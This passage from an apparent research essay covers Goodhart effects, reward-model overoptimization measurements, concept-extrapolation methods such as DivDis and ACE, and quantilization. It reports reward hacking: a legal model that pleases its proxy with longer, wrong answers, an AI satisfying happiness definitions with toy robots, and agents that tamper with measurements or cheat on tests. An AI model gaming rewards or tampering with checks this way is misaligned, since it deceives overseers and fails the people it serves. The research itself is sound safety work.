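If true value and the error in the score have equal variances, a case that scores 6 is worth 3 on average, but a higher score still means a higher expected value. The same applies to the person with the strongest grip, since grip strength is a slightly noisy guide to arm strength.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a proxy tracks the target in ordinary cases but not in the extreme cases that optimization selects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained on answers among which the longer ones are always better. The model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, although at some length the extra words stop helping. Beyond that length, an answer with a higher score can have a lower true value.

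Extremal Goodhart can occur in an additional way when a word has several senses. A learner can label every ordinary case correctly without knowing how the senses combine, as with the undetermined number *c*, but in extreme cases the right answer may depend entirely on how they combine.

### How an optimizer rearranges the clusters

So far the optimizer has chosen from a fixed range of lives. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, points out that a powerful optimizer also creates new cases, and that this can change which groupings look natural. We count penguins as birds because no other living animals are more like penguins than birds are. Suppose someone filled the world with panguens, an invented group of cold-climate animals that includes penguins. Panguens waddle on land, swim well and can all interbreed. Most are mammals, and many are almost penguins. A learner looking for clusters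 would now group penguins with the other panguens instead of with birds, even though penguins themselves had not changed.

Armstrong gives the example of an AI with the goal of making humans happy. Suppose it defines humans as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails, and happiness as smiling with raised levels of certain hormones. These definitions work fairly well for the creatures that exist now. But the AI could build a tiny toy robot that satisfies them, with a painted smile and some of the hormones around its processor. A more powerful AI can make more kinds of things that don't exist yet, and the definitions classify those things badly.

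The same thing can happen in our example. Suppose a prototype learner keeps updating its average, and an optimizer adds as many lives at (10,10) as there were good lives in the table. If the learner counts the added lives as good, its good prototype moves from (2,2) to (6,6). The contented life at (4,0) is now 6.3 from the good prototype and 4 from the life with neither good, so its score falls from 0.76 to 0.09. The learner no longer classifies it as good, although neither the life nor the rater's opinion of it has changed.

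One reader of Armstrong's argument suggested defining categories by their history, which no optimizer can change. Penguins are birds because they descend from birds, however many panguens there are. This is harder for "happy human", because if we want an AI to make more people happy, the AI has to be part of the history of their happiness. Another test, suggested by Boyd's theory, is whether the mechanism that normally produces the signs of happiness is at work. The toy robots would fail this test, but a learner that had learned only the signs couldn't apply it.

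### How fragile is value?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile because it has several dimensions, and losing just one could make the future worthless. An AI that understood everything about our values except boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. One that left out the value we place on contact with reality might put everyone into experience machines like Nozick's. One that ignored consciousness might build a flourishing civilization that nobody experiences.

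The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that extremal Goodhart comes closest to a formal argument for this claim. A slightly wrong utility function may agree with the right one within a limited range. An extreme optimizer searches a far larger space, where the two no longer agree, so the wrong function's ranking of an outcome as best is no evidence of the outcome's true value. The expected value of that outcome is about the same as that of a random arrangement of matter, and most such arrangements are worth very little.

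Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down. It may also prove too much, since nothing in it is specific to machines and people's values differ too. Some of Carlsmith's friends don't object to repeated bliss or experience machines, so by this reasoning Yudkowsky would find a future they designed worthless. Taken far enough, the argument would make everyone a threat to everyone else's values, and even to those of their own younger selves. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would make a future far better than one full of paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended one possible reply, the convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough.

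Yudkowsky's examples also fit poorly with the idea that value is a family resemblance. If the absence of consciousness alone, or of novelty alone, ruins a future, then each is a necessary condition, as in a classical definition. A concept that requires any three of four features is less fragile, at least when an optimizer neglects only one of them. Perhaps value is a mixture, with a few necessary features and many that can replace one another. In that case a learner would most need to distinguish the two, and examples of good lives that all include consciousness won't teach it that consciousness is required.

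Fragility also depends on how strongly the concept is optimized. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which almost any fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Making such a goal safe would require an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is harmless, and an agent whose capability is limited to the right degree produces good results. For instance, a robot with an untrained network falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. In the settings the paper considers, the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing, so Carlsmith's question about how much of the space is bad also applies here.

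### Measurements on reward models

Researchers have measured what happens when they optimize language models against a learned score, beginning with Gao and colleagues in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the "gold standard" to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized against the proxies, and checked how the gold model scored the results. One of their optimization methods was *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score.

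The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far optimization has shifted a model's answers from where they started. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, the gold score would peak at *d* = 2.5 and be back at its starting level at *d* = 5. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. They think that extremal Goodhart caused most of the decline, because regressional Goodhart alone would leave the gold score rising.

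Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported one for methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimization as persisting across all the main training methods. It adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the problem, but less with each round. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) located the turning point by training language models to maximize a reward with no restraint, plotting the results against a gold model several times, and taking the most cautious estimate.

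Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-*n* with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gain in gold score they could reach grew in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99% of the variation. The gain therefore grows very slowly with data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log *M*) by only 40%. The result held even when they randomly changed a third of the labels.

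Aouad and colleagues' theory explains why the amount of comparison data limits how far a proxy can usefully be optimized. If the gold scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution, learning from *M* comparisons is at best like picking the highest of roughly *M* random draws, and the highest draw grows only as √(log *M*). Optimizing further than the comparisons support adds no reliable improvement and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

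Sometimes performance starts to decline almost as soon as training begins. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a model to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the average proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger test of 320 questions, the model gave wrong answers to 141 it had previously got right and corrected only 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

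Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found that, depending on the conditions, optimizing a proxy can make the true reward improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which cites this work, gives the simple case of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so choosing the highest score can't do systematic harm. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimization selects.

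### Are several senses to blame?

None of these measurements shows that a word with several senses causes over-optimization. Gao and colleagues used one fixed gold model, as did Aouad and colleagues, so a single consistent standard produced the labels in each study, but their curves still fell. The legal model was supposed to give correct answers, and that goal is fairly unambiguous too. Over-optimization therefore doesn't require multiple senses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a second source of error, the gap between the labels people give and what they want. If raters use "better" in several senses, the damage would arise in that gap.

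No experiment seems to have isolated this effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues came close when they mixed labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, but they compared reward models on fixed pairs of answers. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a language model on the combined preferences of a large group and a small one, and its answers became slightly worse for the small group. But a minority can lose out to a majority even without extreme optimization, so this result doesn't isolate the effect either.

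A direct test would need two gold models, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety. Researchers could label half of the comparisons with each, train a reward model on the mixture, and track both gold scores as optimization increases. Because mixed labels look much like noisy ones, researchers would also need a control reward model trained on labels from a single gold model, with enough labels flipped at random to make the data equally inconsistent. If the gold scores fell sooner or further with the mixture than with the control, the extra damage would come from the conflict between the two senses rather than from noise.

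## Can a learner be built to keep the different senses of a value word apart?

If optimizing a mixture of two senses does harm, one remedy is to build a learner that keeps them separate. Clustering can sometimes recover hidden subclasses, and a mixture of reward models can sometimes separate groups of raters, but both methods work only if the senses divide the cases or the people into groups. Other proposals rely on a person who answers a few well-chosen questions, a learner that starts with human-like concepts, or an optimizer that stops short of maximizing its objective.

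### Several rules for the same labels

Ordinary training produces one rule even when many would fit the labels. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a network to produce several. Their example is a set of photographs in which the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. A rule about animals fits every label, and so does a rule about backgrounds. The label for one photograph of a cow in a desert would settle which rule was meant. Their method, DivDis, has two stages:

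1. Train a network with several output layers, called *heads*. Each head must fit all the labels, but the heads' answers on a separate set of unlabelled cases should be as close as possible to statistically independent.
2. Find the unlabelled cases on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The first stage minimizes

label error + *λ*₁ × (mutual information between heads) + *λ*₂ × (penalty for lopsided answers)

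The last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled case the same answer. Mutual information measures how much knowing one head's answer reduces uncertainty about another's. Lee and colleagues use it rather than simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the first would still be using the same feature. If each of two heads answers "cow" half the time, their mutual information is 1 bit when they always agree, 1 bit when they always disagree, and 0 when their answers are independent.

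Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on telling land birds from water birds. They removed every labelled photograph with an unusual background, so that a rule about backgrounds fitted the labels perfectly, but kept such photographs in the unlabelled set. An ordinary ensemble of two networks was 34.8% accurate on the worst group of birds. DivDis, with two heads and 16 extra labels to choose between them, reached 82.4%. The extra labels alone don't explain the improvement. Choosing between the two ordinary networks in the same way gave only 36.0%, because neither had learned a good rule about birds.

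DivDis also did well on the images that pair a digit with a photograph, where ordinary networks had ignored the photograph. It reached over 75% accuracy on new combinations, while the other methods did no better than guessing. A single label was enough to pick the right head.

In our table of lives, DivDis would separate different ways of combining the senses of "good", not the senses themselves. Every head has to fit every label, so every head must classify both contented and accomplished lives as good, and none can learn contentment alone. The heads can differ only on lives without labels. If the unlabelled set includes lives with both goods, one head might learn the earlier formula *x* + *y* − 2 + *cxy* with *c* = 1 and another with *c* = −1. These heads would classify the life at (2,2) differently, so the learner would query the rater about it.

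DivDis could separate the senses when they agree on the labelled cases, as the two criteria for "fair" can when groups have equal base rates. When the senses apply to different cases, a developer would also need a way to discover subclasses. One example is "Concept Splitting" in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), which looks for narrower features inside a network's representation of one labelled concept.

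Keeping only one head may also be a mistake. If "fair" has two legitimate senses, choosing the head that matches one person's answers discards the other sense. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) trained ensembles on labels that annotators disagreed about, and found that whether to preserve or suppress disagreement within the ensemble depended on how the annotators disagreed.

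### When features come apart

DivDis needs unlabelled cases in which the rules disagree, and those may not exist yet. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues have studied what a learner should do when such cases appear. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. People could once define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient recover. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing multiple deaths.

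Franklin and colleagues call this *model splintering*, where the features behind a concept separate and the old definition stops working. The response, *concept extrapolation*, is to extend the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They think that every human concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features and can splinter. That is probably too strong, since "bachelor" seems to have a definition, but it fits Boyd's account of goodness well. Armstrong describes a similar case from science in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). When physicists gave up the ether, the results they had based on it did not all become wrong, but they had to carry them over into a new framework.

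*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* turns the problem into a test that uses pictures of smiling and unsmiling faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them. When the word and the expression conflict, the learner should recognize that it could be classifying either emotions or text, and then ask a person. The person's answer determines both the label for that picture and the rule for all the others.

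Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for doing this in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They start from a weakness in DivDis. It asks for independent answers, which assumes that the two concepts disagree on about half of the unlabelled cases. If the right pair of concepts disagrees on only 10% of them, and each concept applies to half of the cases, their mutual information is 0.53 bits, so DivDis would penalize that pair and prefer a wrong pair that happened to be independent. Senses of a value word probably disagree on far fewer than half of ordinary cases, since people would otherwise have noticed the difference long ago.

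ACE asks the heads to disagree only where they already seem inclined to:

1. Train two heads on the labelled cases.
2. For each unlabelled case, calculate how likely it is that the first head says yes and the second no, and the reverse.
3. Select the cases where disagreement is most likely. The number to select depends on a guess at the lowest rate at which the concepts disagree. With 1,000 cases and a guess of 10%, ACE would select 50 cases in each direction.
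4. Train the heads to disagree more confidently on those cases, and leave the others alone.
5. Repeat, starting with very few cases and working up to the full number.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets while varying how often the two concepts disagreed. DivDis got its best results when the concepts disagreed half the time. ACE beat the other methods with a guess of 10% when the true rate was 10%, and with a guess of 50% when the true rate was 50% or more. It did badly with a guess of 50% when the true rate was lower, because it forced the heads to disagree about cases on which the concepts agree.

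They also used the original bird photographs, in which a few labelled birds do appear on unusual backgrounds. All the labels were about birds, but the researchers checked whether one of the heads had learned to classify backgrounds:

| Method | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
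| ACE, guess of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, guess of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

With the better guess, ACE learned a second concept fairly accurately, even though nobody had labelled it. Giving it separate labels for birds and backgrounds raised its accuracy to 94.8% on backgrounds and 75.6% on the worst group of birds, so recording which sense a rater has in mind still helps.

### Evidence from language models

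Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on detecting measurement tampering, using two small language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. In the trusted examples, an outcome is good exactly when the measurements look good, so the labels fit both "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good". In the other examples, an AI agent may have interfered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome, and about 10% of the apparent successes are fake. On one dataset, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method. On the other, it did clearly worse than the best method but much better than the simple ones. The best method relied on several separate measurements for each outcome, which ACE did not use.

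*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found that ensembles of small language models did better than larger single models on data unlike their training data. It also found that a method for learning different features worked on digits and photographs but not on harder tasks with more complex networks. Networks trained to concentrate on difficult examples either reached the same solutions as an ordinary ensemble or learned misleading correlations.

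### What the questions can't settle

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that two heads can satisfy the training objective by disagreeing over an irrelevant feature, as long as they still fit the labels. For example, two classifiers of "good" might disagree based on the length of a life's description. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* also found that this family of methods is highly sensitive to how the data are distributed.

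ACE partly relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis to find the right disagreements. It pushes each head's boundary into regions that contain few cases, on the assumption that human concepts have their boundaries there too. That assumption is reasonable for birds and backgrounds. But if people's lives are spread evenly over an L, there are no sparse regions, and the method provides no good basis for choosing one cut over the other.

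Any method is also limited in what it can work out without asking. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) concludes that two models that agree on every observed case are guaranteed to agree on unseen cases only if we make assumptions about how the unseen cases relate to the observed ones. For example, if we assume that contentment and achievement simply add up, we can infer from the labelled lives that (4,4) is better than (4,0).

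Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, argues that values are harder to extend than scientific concepts. Scientists refined the concept of heat and dropped that of a vital force, depending on what helped them predict the world. An AI that is supposed to prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering just because it doesn't help the AI predict the world. Armstrong adds that unlimited observation and computation would be enough to extend scientific concepts, but extending values involves moral choices that observation alone doesn't settle.

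ACE separated tanks from dark skies in a benchmark where all the tanks were photographed on cloudy days, but Armstrong says a well-trained image model could probably do this just because it has seen so many tanks. Armstrong also expects research on extending values to make AI systems more capable in general, which is a drawback if those systems aren't yet safe.

### Starting with human concepts

A learner might need fewer questions if it already grouped things the way people do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and AI systems have to share concepts before they can share values. Several of the same researchers tested a simple version of this idea in an earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023). For example, if you see someone standing in a bike lane and assume she knows what it is, you might conclude that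 she wants a bicycle to hit her, when more likely she hasn't noticed the lane.

The usual method for inferring values from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people understand their situation. Let *R* be what a person finds rewarding and *T* be how the world works. The usual method looks for the *R* that best explains her actions given *T*. Rane and colleagues replace *T* with *T*′, how she thinks the world works, and infer both at once:

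*P*(*R*, *T*′ | actions) ∝ *P*(actions | *R*, *T*′) × *P*(*R*, *T*′)

They also give a limit on how much a learner can lose by ignoring *T*′. It is proportional to

*γ*/(1 − *γ*)² × (largest reward) × (largest difference between *T* and *T*′)

where *γ* is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the future matters. The first factor is 90 when *γ* is 0.9 and 9,900 when *γ* is 0.99, so the same misunderstanding can cost far more when the learner plans further ahead.

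In their experiment, a simulated person walks through a maze towards a pink or a yellow goal. Some walls have gaps, but some people don't know they can walk through them. A person who prefers pink but doesn't know this can reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes, so she mostly goes to yellow. The usual method inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the method that also inferred what she knew correctly identified her preference for pink.

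Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% correctly inferred that she preferred pink, compared with at least 98% in the three easier cases. The people's average answers correlated at 0.970 with the new method's and 0.757 with the usual method's. Each correlation uses only four cases, so the difference between them is weak evidence, but the usual method clearly failed in the difficult case.

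The method could help a learner interpret labels. A rater might call a life good because she hasn't noticed that the person is lonely, and a learner that took this into account wouldn't conclude that loneliness is harmless. But the researchers told the learner in advance that the gaps were the one thing people might not understand, and nobody has a list of what people might not understand about well-being. The maze also tests whether people know a fact, whereas two people can know all the same facts about a life and still use "good" in different senses.

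### Similarity and ten values

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied value judgments directly. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten values, including honesty and fairness, and judged how similar the actions were. The learner had to find the actions people rated highly, and it did this by trying some of them and receiving a score each time. It was a kind of exemplar model, which predicts the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones.

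The researchers took the similarities between actions from existing language models, and the learner could not change them. They used 16 models that turn sentences into lists of numbers, and asked four GPT models to rate how related each pair of actions was. The learner practised on 25 of the actions for up to 1,000 steps, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

Learners whose similarities were closer to people's chose better actions and made fewer bad choices, both while practising and with the new actions. The similarities between practised and new actions mattered most. A simplified case in their theory explains why. Suppose the learner has tried two actions, with scores *y*₁ and *y*₂ measured from a neutral 0. If the two actions have similarity *c* to each other, and a new action has similarity *g* to both, the predicted score for the new action is

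*g*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *c*)

Suppose both actions score −40, and people would put *c* at 0.5 and *g* at 0.6. The prediction is then −32. A learner that puts *g* at 0.3 predicts −16, which is only half as bad. If it gets *g* right but puts *c* at 0.2, an error of the same size, it predicts −40, which is off by 8 rather than 16.

Human-like similarities gave no significant advantage in predicting how difficult people would find new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends on the person. As one would expect, they also weren't the best choice when the reward was just the number of letters in the description. In simulations, a learner whose similarities were poor enough did worse than one that ignored similarity.

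This is useful evidence that a learner can pick up a value faster if it starts with the right groupings. It is less informative about words with several senses. The researchers averaged 20 people's ratings for each value, which would blend any different senses those people had in mind. Closely related actions can also differ in value, as stealing a wallet and returning a stolen one do. And a learner that shares people's concepts of contentment and achievement would still need to learn how to combine them.

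### Holding the optimizer back

A developer who can't fix the learned concept can limit how hard a system optimizes it. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization*, in which the system picks at random from the better options. It starts with a distribution *P* of ordinary options, for example what people usually do. It ranks them by the learned score, keeps the top share *q*, and chooses among those in proportion to how common they were:

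- if *x* is in the top share *q*: probability of choosing *x* = *P*(*x*)/*q*
- otherwise: 0

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a version that also handles ties by dividing the remaining probability among tied options in proportion to *P*.

A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. If one ordinary option in 10,000 is a disaster that the learner mistakenly scores highest, a maximizer will choose it, but a quantilizer with *q* = 10% will choose it once in 1,000 times. The developer doesn't need to know which option is the disaster.

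In our table, quantilization removes the differences between the learners. The linear, prototype and exemplar learners all rank contented and accomplished lives equally, and above lives with neither good. If *P* is the three groups in the table and *q* is two thirds or less, a quantilizer using any of the three scores will choose contented lives half the time and accomplished lives the other half. It never chooses (10,10), where the learners disagree, but it also never finds a life better than the ones people already lead.

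That drawback makes it tempting to reduce *q*. In the disaster example, the chance of choosing the disaster rises to 1% when *q* is 1%, to 10% when *q* is 0.1%, and to 100% when *q* is 0.01%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to build new agents that also quantilize. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilizing agents whose rewards may be wrong, leaves open how an agent could set its own threshold.

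The best-of-*n* experiments come close to testing quantilization on language models. Best-of-*n* makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as before, so it resembles quantilization with *q* = 1/*n*. The true score rose and then fell as *n* grew, so the right *n* depends on how good the learned score is.

Penalizing distance from known cases has a similar problem. Suppose an optimizer maximizes the linear score *x* + *y* − 2 minus a penalty for each unit of distance from the nearest life labelled good. With a penalty of 1, it still chooses (10,10), which scores 18 − 11.7 = 6.3, compared with 2 for the contented life. With a penalty of 1.5, it chooses the contented or the accomplished life. A small change in the penalty therefore determines whether the system copies a known life or chooses one that nobody has judged, and the labels don't show which penalty is right. Developers commonly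 train language models with a penalty of this kind, using KL divergence as the distance.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimization is unlikely to be a worthwhile safeguard, because it would reduce a system's performance on everything it does. The paper is more positive about limiting how far ahead a system optimizes. It cites work in which Farquhar and colleagues trained language model agents on short-term results and an overseer's approval, with no updates based on later outcomes. This avoided some kinds of multi-step cheating, including one in a task where an agent writes software tests before the code. But the overseer still has to decide what to approve, and may also use "good" in several senses.

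### Every sense or any sense

If a learner does keep the senses apart, a system that acts on them still needs a rule for combining them. One cautious-sounding rule is to require every sense to reach a threshold, which amounts to judging each life by its lowest score. Here are three simple rules applied to our example:

| Life | Label | Minimum | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | good | 0 | 4 | 4 |
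| (0,4) | good | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (0,0) | not good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2,2) | none | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose a life needs a score of at least 2 to count as good. The minimum then rejects both kinds of life that the rater labelled good and accepts only the life that nobody labelled. It also can't distinguish a contented life from one with neither good. The maximum and the sum both fit the labels, because each accepts a life that is good in either sense. The labels therefore rule out the minimum but don't settle which of the other two to use.

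The minimum suits other words better. If a chatbot's answer has to be both helpful and safe, instructions for making a weapon shouldn't pass, however helpful they are. So whether something must satisfy every sense or at least one depends on the word, and perhaps on the occasion.

A rule that labels ordinary cases correctly can also be risky to optimize. Suppose limited resources keep *x*² + *y*² from exceeding 100. An optimizer using the maximum will choose (10,0) or (0,10), giving up one good entirely, while either of the other rules leads it to about (7.1,7.1). If either good is enough, giving up the other may be acceptable. But the rater called a life with no achievement good when the alternative was a life with nothing, and might not want people to lose achievement they already have.

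A system could also aim to reach its targets and then stop. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) is about policies that meet targets on several criteria on average. An equal mix of contented and accomplished lives would meet a target of 2 for both goods on average, even if no single life met both targets. That would suit someone who thinks either good is enough, but not someone who thinks every life needs some of each.

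It may be impossible to satisfy every sense of "fair" completely. The program in the earlier example had equal precision for both groups but false positive rates of 20% and 5%. It would pass a rule that allows a gap of 15 percentage points between those rates but fail one that allows only 10. Whoever sets the permitted gap decides how to trade one sense of "fair" against the other.

### Who decides

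Developers now make many of these decisions when they choose the number of heads, the size of a penalty or the formula for a total score, often without presenting them as decisions about values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects to the common practice of representing a person's values as a single utility function, because a single number loses the hierarchical relations between those values. The lives at (4,0), (0,4) and (2,2) all total 4, but the total doesn't show which goods each life has or whether the person wanted one good for the sake of the other.

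Franklin and colleagues note that parliaments already spend much of their time clarifying concepts when new situations arise, and that dictionaries regularly update their definitions. For a word like "fair" in court decisions, it seems better for a legislature or a court to set the permitted gap in public than for a company to set it in code. For "a life that goes well", people might reasonably want to choose the sense themselves, so a system could keep both senses and ask each person.

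Asking works differently depending on whether the person already has an answer. Tests of DivDis and ACE always have a correct label, because the animal in the desert is either a cow or a camel. But a rater who has never considered a life at (2,2) may have no view about it until the system asks. Her answer would then settle how she uses "good" from then on, rather than report a concept she already had. Boyd could likewise say that the definition of death changed because doctors discovered which of the old features mattered, while others would say that people chose a new definition because the old one had become inconvenient.

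Asking raters again later only partly tests whether they had a settled view, since someone who made up her mind on the spot may remember what she said. Varying the order of the questions would reveal more. If raters who have just read about an exhausted high achiever prefer the balanced life, and those who have just read about a bored but comfortable person don't, many of them probably had no settled view. The experiments with DivDis, ACE and human-like similarities did not include a test of this kind.

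If people settle the concept as they answer, the choice of questions affects the result. DivDis picks the cases on which its heads disagree most. These are likely to be unusual lives, and a rater's first few answers about them could determine which rule the system applies to everyone. A developer could reduce this influence by varying the order of the questions between people, letting them say they have no view, and keeping more than one head wherever the answers depend on the order.
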